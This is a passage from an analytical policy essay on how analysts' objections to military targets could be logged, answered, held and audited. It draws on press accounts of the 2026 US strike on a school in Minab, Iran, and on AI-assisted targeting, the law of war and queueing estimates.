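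A command could estimate both rates by running the planted-error test described earlier as an exercise, without telling analysts which folders were false. Forty planted errors would be enough to distinguish a staff that catches half of them from one that catches a fifth. Analysts would have to work at their usual pace and under the usual pressure from superiors. Otherwise, the exercise would measure how well they check targets when they have time.

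## Would a logged objection reach the decision-maker and be answered?

Press accounts of the American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, describe two ways a recorded warning can fail to stop a strike. In 2019 an analyst recorded that the site had changed, but the tool they used had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the people choosing targets. In early 2026 other warnings, about the age of the intelligence, reached senior commanders, who went ahead anyway. This is probably the closest real test of an objection channel, though an imperfect one, because the analyst was apparently not disputing a planned strike and software generated the later warnings.

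### The strike and the death toll

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that was once part of the base. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the two-storey building and its grounds, according to the Bloomberg investigation *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Just Security reports three missiles. The Bloomberg investigation is based on interviews with officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

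The physical evidence of American responsibility is strong. Military analysts told NPR that no Iranian missile resembled the one in a video of the attack, and OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) adds that only the United States uses Tomahawks in this war. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had reached the same conclusion by 11 March. The government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested that Iran might have fired the missile, and in July he said nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

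The number of dead is disputed. Iranian state media first reported at least 175, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), and later reported 168 children and 14 adults. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. A Bulgarian news report, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, attributes the same numbers to the local prosecutor's office, so Amnesty's count may also depend partly on Iranian officials. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted an Iranian-American journalist who said only the Iranian government had confirmed any toll.

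In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. In response, the White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, and said that Iran alone had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

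### A note outside the target database

Anyone with access to commercial satellite images could have seen that the site had changed. A wall divided the school from the base, and the Los Angeles Times describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. It is harder to establish what people inside the US government noticed. Most of the public account comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg or CNN. Many other outlets repeat those interviews, so a claim that appears in ten articles may come from only two or three people.

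Officials told Bloomberg that one analyst detected changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them. The system that held the remarks was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which is used for targeting. A CNN source gave a similar account. Nobody has published the remarks, so it is unclear whether the analyst wrote that the building was a school or only that someone had built a wall. A remark about a wall would have given a later reader much less reason to stop the strike.

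The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the databases involved. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the authoritative one. People reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody updated the record.

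In principle the analyst could have sent a data change request to the organisation that owned the record. It is unclear from the accounts whether the analyst tried. An objection channel that opened only when someone nominated a target might not have helped, because nobody may have been proposing to strike the building in 2019. To be useful in such a case, the channel would have to accept objections to a record years before anyone wanted to act on it.

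### Warnings that commanders did receive

On 7 July 2026 CNN reported that the Pentagon's targeting systems had marked some records of Iranian targets as outdated. Common Dreams quotes the warnings as saying the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in the rush to build target lists, and that it contributed directly to the strike on an Iranian school.

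The age limits in American targeting standards exist to produce such warnings. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders received the warning and disregarded it.

Secondhand versions of the CNN report differ on when a target needed a senior officer's approval. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) describes approval as required for any target to go on a strike list, while in the Bulgarian report the warnings triggered the requirement. If the Bulgarian version is right, the Pentagon already had something close to a soft hold, and commanders lifted it at the start of a war.

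Analysts tried to update the records before the attack but couldn't finish. They started with mobile targets and higher-threat sites, according to a CNN report cited in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Fixed sites came later, and many stayed unchecked. This order makes sense as a way to protect troops, because a missile launcher can kill soldiers within hours, but it left old information in the records about buildings that analysts could have checked at any time in the preceding weeks.

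The skipped work may not have been enormous. If finding and reading one recent image takes ten minutes, doing so for 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. Full vetting would take far longer, and the list probably kept changing until the last night. But a recent image alone could have alerted analysts to the problem at Minab. Harici, again drawing on CNN, mentions one from December 2025 that shows dozens of children playing in the schoolyard.

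Other details remain unclear. People briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times that officers at US Central Command (Centcom) had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data. Newser reports that The Washington Post's sources said someone had categorised the building as a factory and possibly confused it with a nearby arms depot. If so, a correction filed under the base's name might not have appeared in the "factory" folder. It is also unclear whether Centcom requested the optional vetting by outside agencies. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip that step for a campaign's opening strikes.

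### Did AI contribute?

The best-supported account is that people entered an incorrect record into a process that used AI, and that some of them expected the software to catch the mistake. The Los Angeles Times reports that the site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, went into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Staff once needed hours to prepare such lists and assess how the targets fitted the operation's aims, but much of that work took several minutes with Maven.

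Some Centcom personnel thought Maven would flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Officials involved in the inquiry said these personnel relied on Maven too much. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says.

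If CNN's account is also correct, the target databases had already produced much the same warning that these staff expected from Maven. Nobody has reported whether the databases' warnings carried over to Maven. Someone working only in Maven might have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that a person or the software had checked the date.

Several former military officials told Semafor in March that people were to blame. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises their view that clear signs of a school were overlooked because of human intelligence failures. This is broadly consistent with Bloomberg's account, because trusting software to do a check it was not built to do is also a human error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that there is no public evidence that AI chose to attack the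 school. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if that number is right, it does not show that the model suggested the school.

There were also fewer people who could object. The Pentagon had cut Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no member of any such team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the group out of the planning. A review was not mandatory, and the Los Angeles Times adds that one might not have raised questions about the site. Still, these specialists map the civilian environment around a target as part of their job, and that work can produce factual objections.

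### The Dissent Channel and the duty to reply

The 2019 analyst apparently had no right to an answer, but American diplomats do, at least on paper, through the State Department's Dissent Channel. The department created the channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for staff who disagree with a policy and cannot get a proper hearing in the usual way. The department's Foreign Affairs Manual requires the Policy Planning Staff, which advises the secretary of state, to acknowledge each message within two working days and pass it to senior officials. A substantive reply should normally follow within 30 to 60 working days.

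The best-known messages reached senior officials but didn't change the policy. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dacca, forwarded a protest from American staff about their government's silence while the Pakistani army killed civilians. The Nixon administration continued to support Pakistan. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government, but President Obama did not order them. A secretary of state can read an argument carefully and still disagree, so these cases don't prove the channel useless. Its wider effect is hard to measure because the department keeps most messages confidential and a policy can change for many reasons.

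A case from Afghanistan shows that these deadlines would be too long for a war. On 13 July 2021, 23 members of the US embassy in Kabul sent a message warning that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, later said he had read it and responded. Kabul fell on 15 August, 23 working days after the message, before even the shorter reply period of 30 working days had run out.

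Photographs can settle some targeting disputes, which makes those disputes easier to answer than policy disputes such as whether the United States should bomb Syria. A recent photograph can often show whether a building has a playground, for example, so many objections about buildings could realistically be answered within hours. Ordinary duty officers would have to answer them, because an office that drafts replies for a cabinet secretary could not handle dozens a day.

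The two-day acknowledgement is the part most worth copying. It is separate from the answer and shows the sender that the message has reached the responsible office. If the tool used in 2019 had required an acknowledgement from the owner of the target record, the analyst would have learned within days that none had come and could have sent the information another way. Software can issue a receipt automatically, but the receipt should come from the system that holds the target record, because the tool where the analyst typed the note can only confirm that it saved the text.

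### Four rules drawn from Minab

The objection has to stay with the target record. The simplest way is to attach it to the building's permanent identification number and coordinates, so that anyone who later opens a folder on the site sees it. If the Washington Post's sources are right that someone had listed the school as a factory, the coordinates matter because a search by position could find the note even if the two records had different names. The objection would also have to stay open after its author changed jobs, since nearly seven years passed between the note and the strike.

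An analyst may write an objection in a system that most targeting staff lack the clearance to use. In that case, the target record could show only that an objection exists, its general ground and an office to call. Staff would also see some irrelevant notes, such as a remark about a new roof. The short list of permitted grounds set out earlier would help, because a hurried reader would learn more from a field marked "possible protected site" than from a general comment.

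The Pentagon's changes since the strike only partly address the problem. Centcom, the Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software, which now rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the software had already caught some anomalies. But Maven cannot correct the authoritative database on its own. Unless a person enters the correction there, a warning in Maven could remain separate from the official record, much as the 2019 note did.

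The approver must open the objection. This rule addresses the commanders' reported decision to bypass warnings about old intelligence, although it might not have stopped them. Such a warning can apply to hundreds of targets at once, so it has the same weakness as the Australian bias flag. An objection that identifies a probable school is more useful, but the approver could miss it among the general warnings. The software should therefore show factual objections separately and exclude disputed targets from any approval of a whole list. At two minutes each, reading 50 objections would take an hour and forty minutes. On the first day of the Iran war, that would have been hard for one commander but manageable for several officers with delegated authority.

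It is better to make the approver identify the disputed claim and link to the evidence that answers it, because a record that they opened a page does not prove that they read it. For Minab, the disputed claim would have been that the building still belonged to the Revolutionary Guard. The approver would have needed more recent evidence than the old record, and searching for it would probably have revealed the school.

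An officer who overrides an objection should have to sign for the decision and give a reason. Press accounts of Minab refer to "senior commanders", and outsiders cannot tell how many there were or whether each knew about the warning for this site. A signature for each disputed target would settle that. It might also change the decision, since an officer may be more hesitant to sign for a possible school than for a list of hundreds of military sites. "Expediency" should not be enough on its own, just as "operational necessity" is not enough for expedited vetting. The officer would have to state why this target could not wait, for example because a ship was about to leave port.

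Officers might paste the same sentence into every form. Investigators could detect this afterwards, but only if they compare the entries. A commander in a hurry might also delegate the signing to a junior officer, so the rule should limit how far down the chain of command it can be delegated.

The rules must state what happens when nobody answers an objection. After 2019, the old classification stayed in force when nobody answered. Under a better rule, if a note about a building's use went unanswered for, say, 30 days, the record would be marked "unverified", and nobody could put the building on a strike list without a recent image and a fresh description. In wartime the deadline would have to be hours or minutes, as in the illustrative terms given earlier.

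This reversal has drawbacks. A mistaken note could weaken a sound record, and if the DIA were short of staff, thousands of records might become unverified before a war. Commanders would then have to choose, as in February 2026, between striking on old intelligence and checking it first. The rule would at least identify the buildings about which someone had raised a specific doubt. At Minab that might have been one building among hundreds whose records were merely old, and it would have been much easier to check that one than all of them just before a war.

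### Answering after the strike

Some overridden objections will concern targets that cannot wait. The fallback is an audit after the strike, in which someone checks whether the objector was right, tells the objector the result and corrects the record. The audit comes too late to protect the people hit by that strike, but it can prevent a similar mistake later in the same campaign if its findings quickly reach the staff preparing new targets.

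Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike at Minab, according to the Los Angeles Times. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN) that analysts completed the first two stages of the battle damage assessment within a week. Those stages address basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target and damaged it.

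In the slower third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Three sources told CNN that this stage almost always follows a noteworthy strike, but that nobody had ordered it by early July. A US official said that a separate investigation, led by someone outside Centcom, was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of CNN's sources disputed this. The official's reasoning has some force, since agencies that supplied the old data should not judge their own part in the error.

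That argument does not explain why so few people had access to the early findings. CNN's sources said Centcom had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, though the information might have helped commanders who were still striking Iran. The investigator submitted findings in April. The official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed more examination. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth's advisers intended to delay releasing the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon responded that the investigation was still going on.

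Centcom tightened its procedures and software in the meantime, so the military evidently learned something before the public did. But the case shows that an audit is weak when it depends on the command whose decision is in question, because that command can decline to order a review or restrict its results. Overriding a factual objection should therefore trigger an audit automatically. An office outside the command should receive the folder, the objection and the stated reason as soon as the override happens, before anyone knows whether the strike went wrong.

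The auditors would also need to produce two separate reports. The first, due within perhaps 72 hours, would cover only what the building was and whether the objection was correct. A longer inquiry could then deal with fault. Combining them would give everyone a reason to wait for the lawyers while staff kept using the database that produced the error. The first report also could not rely on the original target folder, which at Minab described a Revolutionary Guard facility.

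A large number of objections is easier to handle after a strike than before it. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts file 50 objections a day and officers override 40 of them. A 38-day campaign would then produce 1,520 overrides. At three hours each, auditing them all would take 4,560 hours, or full-time work for 15 people throughout the campaign. Unlike a hold, an audit delays no aircraft, and staff in the United States could do much of the work.

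A smaller team could review a random sample of overridden objections. In one of the earlier calculations, 9% of objections were sound. If officers overrode objections without regard to their merit, a sample of 150 overrides would include about 14 sound objections, and the auditors could estimate the true share at between 4% and 14%. On the same assumptions, 150 undisputed strikes would include only about one wrong target. The comparison would show that analysts' objections identified wrong targets better than chance, even though most were mistaken. If officers were good at recognising sound objections, fewer than 9% of the overridden ones would be sound, so the audit would test the officers as well as the analysts.

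A sample of that size would leave nine in ten overrides unexamined, perhaps including one that involved a second school. The sensible compromise is to check every overridden objection about a possible protected site and sample the rest. Some checks would be inconclusive, because it may be impossible to tell what a burnt-out truck was carrying, and a force without troops on the ground often can't inspect a building. Auditors should be able to record these cases as "unknown", because otherwise a command could count them all as sound overrides.

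Each audit also needs a fixed deadline. Under the House version of the 2027 defence bill, the House Armed Services Committee would receive the final Minab report within 30 days of its completion. But the Pentagon decides when the investigation is complete, and in October it still described the work as unfinished. A 30-day deadline counted from the day of the strike would have expired in March.

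## Can disputed targets be held at wartime volume?

Holding a disputed target prevents a strike while someone checks it, whereas an audit afterward can only correct the record. International law already requires some of this restraint. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. When in doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a school, a house or a place of worship is not in military use. Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

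The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel has not joined. Sari (2026) writes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the duty to verify still binds both countries as customary law, the rules that states accept through general practice.

### The legal duties behind a hold

Sari breaks verification into four tasks. The attacker has to gather information about the target, judge how reliable that information is, decide whether the law permits an attack, and confirm that the target about to be hit is the one the staff checked. An analyst could object to a failure in any of the four. In the warehouse example, the informant's old report raised doubts about reliability, and the people queuing for food raised doubts about whether the law permitted a strike.

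The duty lasts until the attack begins. Sari cites Danish and Norwegian manuals which state that including a target on an approved list does not discharge the duty, because current intelligence must still support the designation. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the formation moves out. A late objection is therefore legally relevant even if the commander signed the list the day before.

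In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006), Jean-François Quéguiner, then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, came close to describing a hold on disputed targets. His example is an aircrew ordered to bomb a command centre who notice a protective emblem, such as a red cross, on the building. In his view, they must suspend the attack, report what they saw and ask for confirmation. The attack stays suspended unless they receive information confirming that the building is military.

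An analyst's objection will usually be less clear evidence of a mistake than a red cross on a roof. It may leave a commander in doubt without making any mistake apparent. The commander must then verify the target, but only as far as is feasible. The treaty's presumption about buildings is also limited to places normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as schools, and might not cover a walled warehouse of uncertain ownership.

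States disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack. A Red Cross commentary on the protocol calls for more information even if the doubt is slight, a standard that many lawyers reject as unrealistic. Sari finds that Britain refers to "substantial doubt", while Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage at stake and the harm a misidentification would cause.

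American policy moved closer to the treaty in July 2023. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual had previously warned that a presumption of civilian status would probably put civilians at greater risk. The new text, quoted in Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives, though a footnote qualifies this rule. The Department of Defense's general counsel said in the announcement that the revision provided greater clarity. A lawyer who used to advise on targets found it less clear, writing in a companion article on practical concerns, Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, that doubt almost always exists in targeting and that advisers could not say how much certainty overcomes the presumption.

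If any doubt could trigger a hold, almost everything would stop, which is another reason to require a specific factual ground. Even with that limit, a hold would go further than the treaty, which gives analysts no procedure and sets no deadline for a reply. Such a procedure matters particularly for this kind of software because, as SIPRI's *AWS and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025) explains, a wrong suggestion harms people only if someone acts on it, whereas an autonomous weapon can harm them directly. SIPRI concludes that safeguards must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

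### Eighty-six seconds, or half an hour

In War on the Rocks, Summers gets about 86 seconds per target by dividing the 86,400 seconds in a day by 1,000 strikes. A single team would have that long for each target if it took them one after another. Twenty teams working in parallel could spend 20 times as long on each, or almost 29 minutes.

To spend half an hour on each of 1,000 nominations a day, a command would need 500 staff-hours, or about 21 people working at any moment and 63 across three eight-hour shifts. A staff of 63 would be about three times the size of the XVIII Airborne Corps's 2022 team. But adding teams does not speed up a step that only one person can perform. A commander who insisted on personally approving all 1,000 strikes would have 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping.

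The number of nominations matters more to an objection channel than the number of strikes. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, also put the number of AI-generated targets for the first day in Iran at roughly 1,000. If they are right, 1,000 nominations is a fair assumption for a very busy day.

The American goal of 1,000 targets an hour would leave under four seconds for each decision, as Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* points out. Twenty teams working in parallel would have 72 seconds per decision. A half-hour check of each target would require 500 people on duty at any moment, or 1,500 over a full day. The published totals for Iran are far below this rate, but a military that reached it could not check every target by adding a few more reviewers.

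### How many reviewers, and how many targets waiting?

A hold requires detailed work only on disputed targets. In one of the invented cases used earlier, analysts objected to 95 of 1,000 nominations in a day. If each dispute took one reviewer two hours, also an invented figure, the 95 disputes would require 190 staff-hours. Eight reviewer posts staffed around the clock would supply 192, just enough in theory. Filling those posts would take 24 people on eight-hour shifts, plus more to cover illness and days off.

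Two spare hours a day is almost no slack, because objections arrive in clusters, some disputes take much longer than others, and reviewers can't save idle time in the morning for the evening. With eight reviewers, the standard formula for a queue with random arrivals and variable review times gives a long-run average wait of 23 hours before anyone opens a new dispute. A ninth reviewer would cut the wait to about 70 minutes, and a tenth to about 23 minutes.

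The average would take many months to reach 23 hours, so a short war might end first. But the same assumptions give a backlog of about 50 unopened disputes after 38 days, the period covered by the White House's count of American strikes on Iran. A command that cut one reviewer to save money could make a tolerable delay serious.

Little's law, which the American researcher John Little proved in 1961, gives the number of targets on hold:

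targets on hold = disputes arriving per hour × average hours each dispute lasts

Ninety-five disputes a day is about four an hour. If each lasts four hours from objection to settlement, about 16 targets will be on hold at any moment. If each lasts 12 hours, about 48 will be. The illustrative terms set out earlier allow about 13 hours for a dispute over a building. Even if every dispute took that long, about 51 targets would be on hold at any moment, or about 5% of the day's nominations.

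The table varies the number of disputes and the work each one takes. All its inputs are invented. The fourth column gives the minimum number of reviewers, so a real staff would need at least one more in the tighter cases.

| Disputes a day | Staff-hours per dispute | Staff-hours a day | Fewest reviewers on duty | Targets on hold if each dispute lasts 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 30 | 2 | about 8 |
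| 55 | 2 | 110 | 5 | about 28 |
| 95 | ½ | about 48 | 2 | about 48 |
| 95 | 2 | 190 | 8 | about 48 |
| 95 | 6 | 570 | 24 | about 48 |
| 250 | 2 | 500 | 21 | 125 |

A headquarters with hundreds of staff could manage these numbers, except perhaps those in the last two rows. But at 1,000 nominations an hour, the same objection rate would produce 95 disputes an hour. The command would need 190 reviewers on duty at all times, and if each dispute lasted 12 hours, 1,140 targets would be on hold at any time.

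Faster reading would not necessarily shorten the holds, because much of a dispute may be spent waiting. In the warehouse example, the major waited two hours and forty minutes for a drone. If each of the 95 disputes needed an hour of drone footage, four drones would have to be overhead day and night, again with almost no slack. The drones would also be needed for other work, and Sari notes that a commander may legitimately weigh competing demands on scarce reconnaissance when deciding which checks are feasible. A recent satellite image that has already been bought would often be a cheaper way to end a dispute.

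Objections may also come in surges that the averages don't show. Suppose the 95 objections arrive in the six hours before a first night of bombing. Eight reviewers together can settle about four an hour, so some 70 disputes would still be open when the last objection came in, and the final ruling would come almost 24 hours after the first objection. Reviewers would have to take disputes in order of planned strike time instead of arrival, and planners would have to expect some targets to miss the first night.

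### When another target can take its place

Whether holding 48 targets is a problem depends on how many others are ready. Suppose a command has 1,000 approved nominations and enough aircraft and missiles for 340 strikes the next day. With 48 on hold, 952 remain, so the force can still carry out 340 strikes by replacing any disputed target with the next one on the list.

Holding a disputed target then loses only the difference in military value between it and its replacement, which may be very small. For example, planners might score the disputed target at 10 and its replacement at 9, with a wrong target worth nothing. In the more pessimistic of the earlier calculations, only 9% of objections were sound, so striking a disputed target at once would be worth 9.1 on average, compared with just under 9 for the replacement. The hold loses less than a fifth of a point, without counting the civilians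 it might save, and the force can strike the original target later if it proves genuine. If 53% of objections are sound, the disputed target is worth only 4.7 on average and the commander gains by switching.

This is the best argument that a wartime force can tolerate holds on disputed targets. It also suggests that software makes holds less disruptive, because when a system proposes far more targets than the force can strike, the force can strike another target instead. But more nominations also bring more disputes, so the command would have to spend some of the time it saved reviewing them.

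The Iran campaign may have met the condition after its first days, when a shortage of long-range missiles apparently slowed it more than a shortage of targets did. The law also supports choosing among targets, because Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to pick the military objective that endangers civilians least when several offer a similar advantage. Quéguiner gives the example of a telephone exchange in a city and a transmission line far from any town. He considers the rule binding but acknowledges that two targets may seldom offer an identical advantage.

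However, staff must already have validated the replacement, chosen an aim point and estimated civilian harm, and the aircraft must carry a suitable weapon. Air sorties take days to plan, so a crew cannot switch to an unprepared target an hour before take-off. A command could keep a reserve list about as long as the expected number of holds, or roughly 50 targets in the example. The list would need targets in different locations and suited to different weapons, since an aircraft flying south with small bombs could not strike a bunker in the north.

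Holding a disputed target also loses more when the next target scores much lower. If the disputed target is worth 10 and the next one 5, and 9% of objections are sound, the hold loses about four points on average. A commander will rightly resist delaying a strike on an enemy headquarters to hit an empty store instead.

### Targets without a substitute

A fleeting target can disappear during the hold. Suppose mobile launchers stay in view for an average of 30 minutes and are equally likely to vanish at any moment. A two-minute hold would lose about 6% of them, a ten-minute hold 28% and an hour-long hold 86%. Even if another launcher is available to strike, the one that disappeared can still fire.

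Quéguiner accepts that officers need a faster analysis, with criteria fixed in advance, for targets that emerge suddenly, but he insists that it leave room for practical precautions. He cites evidence from Iraq in 2003 that estimates of civilian harm usually worked well for planned strikes but much less well for emerging targets, where staff had too little time to be precise. Mistakes may therefore be most common in the strikes that leave the least time for a hold.

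During its 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, NATO suspended an operation for more than 20 minutes to check a target. On 14 April, after several attacks on what they believed was a military convoy, planners began to doubt that it was one, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large columns. They sent a slower, more stable aircraft to look, and it reported both military and civilian vehicles. NATO then cancelled the remaining attacks. The pause was practical because NATO could send another aircraft and the convoy was still there to inspect. Quéguiner notes that the planners could still bear responsibility for failing to have those doubts before the first attacks.

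Targets that threaten friendly forces are different because people on the attacker's side may die during a delay. Striking a launcher elsewhere does not protect an airbase from one that is about to fire at it. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, lists the urgency and importance of destroying a target among the factors that can affect which precautions are feasible. The exception for imminent attacks applies here, but it needs limits, because almost any weapons store threatens someone eventually. The officer could be required to name the unit in danger and say when the attack is likely. "Crew is fuelling a launcher within range of the base" might qualify, but "enemy missiles threaten the region" would be too vague.

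In a coordinated attack, the value of one target can depend on the others. Quéguiner describes a plan to stop an enemy army by destroying every bridge across a river. If a hold spares one bridge, the army can still cross, and the strikes on the others may achieve little. In an opening air attack, the same problem could arise with a radar that covers the route of dozens of aircraft. Removing the radar from the target list could mean postponing all of those flights or sending them past a working air defence.

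Some lawyers have argued that individual crews in coordinated operations should trust the planners' assessment. Quéguiner rejects this as a general rule. In his example, a tank driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under a bridge must at least suspend the attack so that the civilians can leave, or ask for confirmation of the order. Crews must still consider pausing, although coordination makes it harder to do so.

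Planners often know the targets of an opening strike well in advance. Two reviewers working eight-hour days could complete the 190 staff-hours needed for 95 disputes in two weeks, though the same work would overwhelm them if it all fell on the last night. A command could open its planned target list to objections long before a possible war, then require a fresh check of targets for which no substitute exists. The hold on the last night would then deal mainly with new information. Early review would have suited a fixed building like the school at Minab, whose outdated record had gone uncorrected for years, but it would not help with launchers that moved on the afternoon before the strike.

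### Hard, soft and expiring holds

A hard hold suits disputed buildings, especially possible protected sites, because the people approving a strike can't get around it by waiting. The drawback is that a backlog of reviews also delays the strikes.

A soft hold causes little delay, so it is practical for vehicles and for targets that threaten troops. It protects civilians only if the officer who can lift it takes the objection seriously. Commanders reportedly failed to do this with the warnings before Minab.

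An expiring hold ends after a fixed period unless someone renews it. This appeals to commanders because they know the longest possible delay as soon as an objection arrives. But it works worst when staff are busiest. In the surge described above, 95 objections arrive over six hours, and eight reviewers together settle four an hour. If each hold expired after four hours, the last would lapse ten hours after the surge began. The reviewers could have settled at most 40 disputes by then, so at least 55 targets would return to the strike list without a ruling.

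This design also has a legal problem. When a hold expires, the commander knows no more about the target than before, so any duty to verify it still applies. Software that changed the target's status from "disputed" to "cleared" would be misleading. A safer version would return the target as "disputed, no ruling" and require an officer to release it by name, which would in effect turn the expiring hold into a soft one.

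It makes more sense for an objection to expire when the facts behind it change than after a fixed period such as four hours. An objection that a bridge is full of refugees could lapse when a new image shows the bridge empty. An objection about a night-time market could lapse at dawn, with the hold on the target returning at dusk.

Using different holds would also reduce the staff needed. Suppose that 20 of the 95 disputes concern possible protected sites or crowds and receive hard holds with two-hour reviews, while the other 75 receive soft holds and ten minutes of work each. The total would fall from 190 staff-hours to about 53, which three reviewers on duty could handle with some slack. Some wrong targets among the 75 would get through, so the command would need to know from past audits which kinds of objection could safely receive soft holds.

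### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of expected civilian deaths is the simplest way to decide which disputes get a hard hold. But the folder's estimate of those deaths may depend on the claim the analyst is disputing, which is also a flaw in the Australian draft procedure.

The threshold should therefore take account of what would happen if the objector were right. In an invented version of the warehouse case, the folder expects two civilian deaths, but a strike during food distribution would kill 60. If experience suggests that 9% of similar objections are sound, the expected number is:

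(0.91 × 2) + (0.09 × 60) = about 7 deaths

With a threshold of five, this calculation would justify a hard hold, though the folder's own estimate would not. The calculation also fits Sari's view that the certainty required should depend partly on how much harm a misidentification would do. The 60 would be a rough guess that an analyst could exaggerate. Standard figures for a school, a clinic or a market at different times of day would limit the exaggeration, and the officer answering the objection could dispute the number without lifting the hold.

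Software could calculate the threshold, but the system that proposed the target would then have some influence over whether anyone could stop the strike. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that such systems can already constrain human involvement in legally significant decisions by helping to identify and nominate targets. A target that may be a school, hospital or place of worship should be put on a hard hold whatever the estimate, because a wrong estimate could otherwise remove protection from the places that need it most.

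### Mass objections and routine overrides

If objections can stop strikes, people can use them to obstruct a campaign. An analyst who opposed the war, or someone with a stolen account, could file 400 plausible objections in a day. At two hours each, reviewing them would take 800 staff-hours, which would fill more than 33 review posts staffed around the clock for a day. One part of the force might also dispute another's targets to get more aircraft for its own targets.

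A strict limit on objections per person would prevent this, but it would also stop an analyst who found the same wrongly dated image in 50 folders from contesting all of them. Grouping objections that rely on the same evidence would work better. A reviewer could rule once on the image and then spend five minutes on each folder checking whether other evidence supports the target. That would take just over six hours instead of 100. The rule requiring a second analyst's signature for batches could also cover unrelated objections once one person had, say, ten open holds. A second analyst is usually available in a headquarters, though perhaps not in the middle of the night.

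The enemy could also exploit predictable holds. Quéguiner recalls that Yugoslav forces used decoys to mislead NATO in 1999 and Britain fed false reports to Germany in the Second World War. An enemy who learned that refrigerated lorries led to a 12-hour delay might park some outside every depot. The protocol forbids using civilians as shields, but a commander can't assume the enemy will obey it. Keeping the exact triggers secret would help, and so would asking for evidence that is hard to stage, such as weeks of past images instead of one photograph from that morning.

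The opposite abuse is for officers to override every objection. A high override rate doesn't prove this by itself. If only 9% of objections are sound, an officer who rejects them all will be right 91% of the time while letting through every wrong target that analysts disputed. A quota for accepted objections would just encourage officers to accept a few unimportant ones.

One remedy is to limit overrides. The commander's delegates might release up to ten disputed targets a day on their own authority and need a superior's signature for any more. This would encourage them to save overrides for urgent targets and let the others wait. Ten is arbitrary, and a heavy day might justify 50, so the superior should be able to raise the limit in advance, for one day, with a written reason. A commander could still get around the limit by pressing analysts to withdraw their objections. The system should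 therefore count withdrawals as well as overrides, and show how soon each withdrawal followed a conversation with a superior, if anyone recorded it.

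## Could someone outside the approving chain rule in time?

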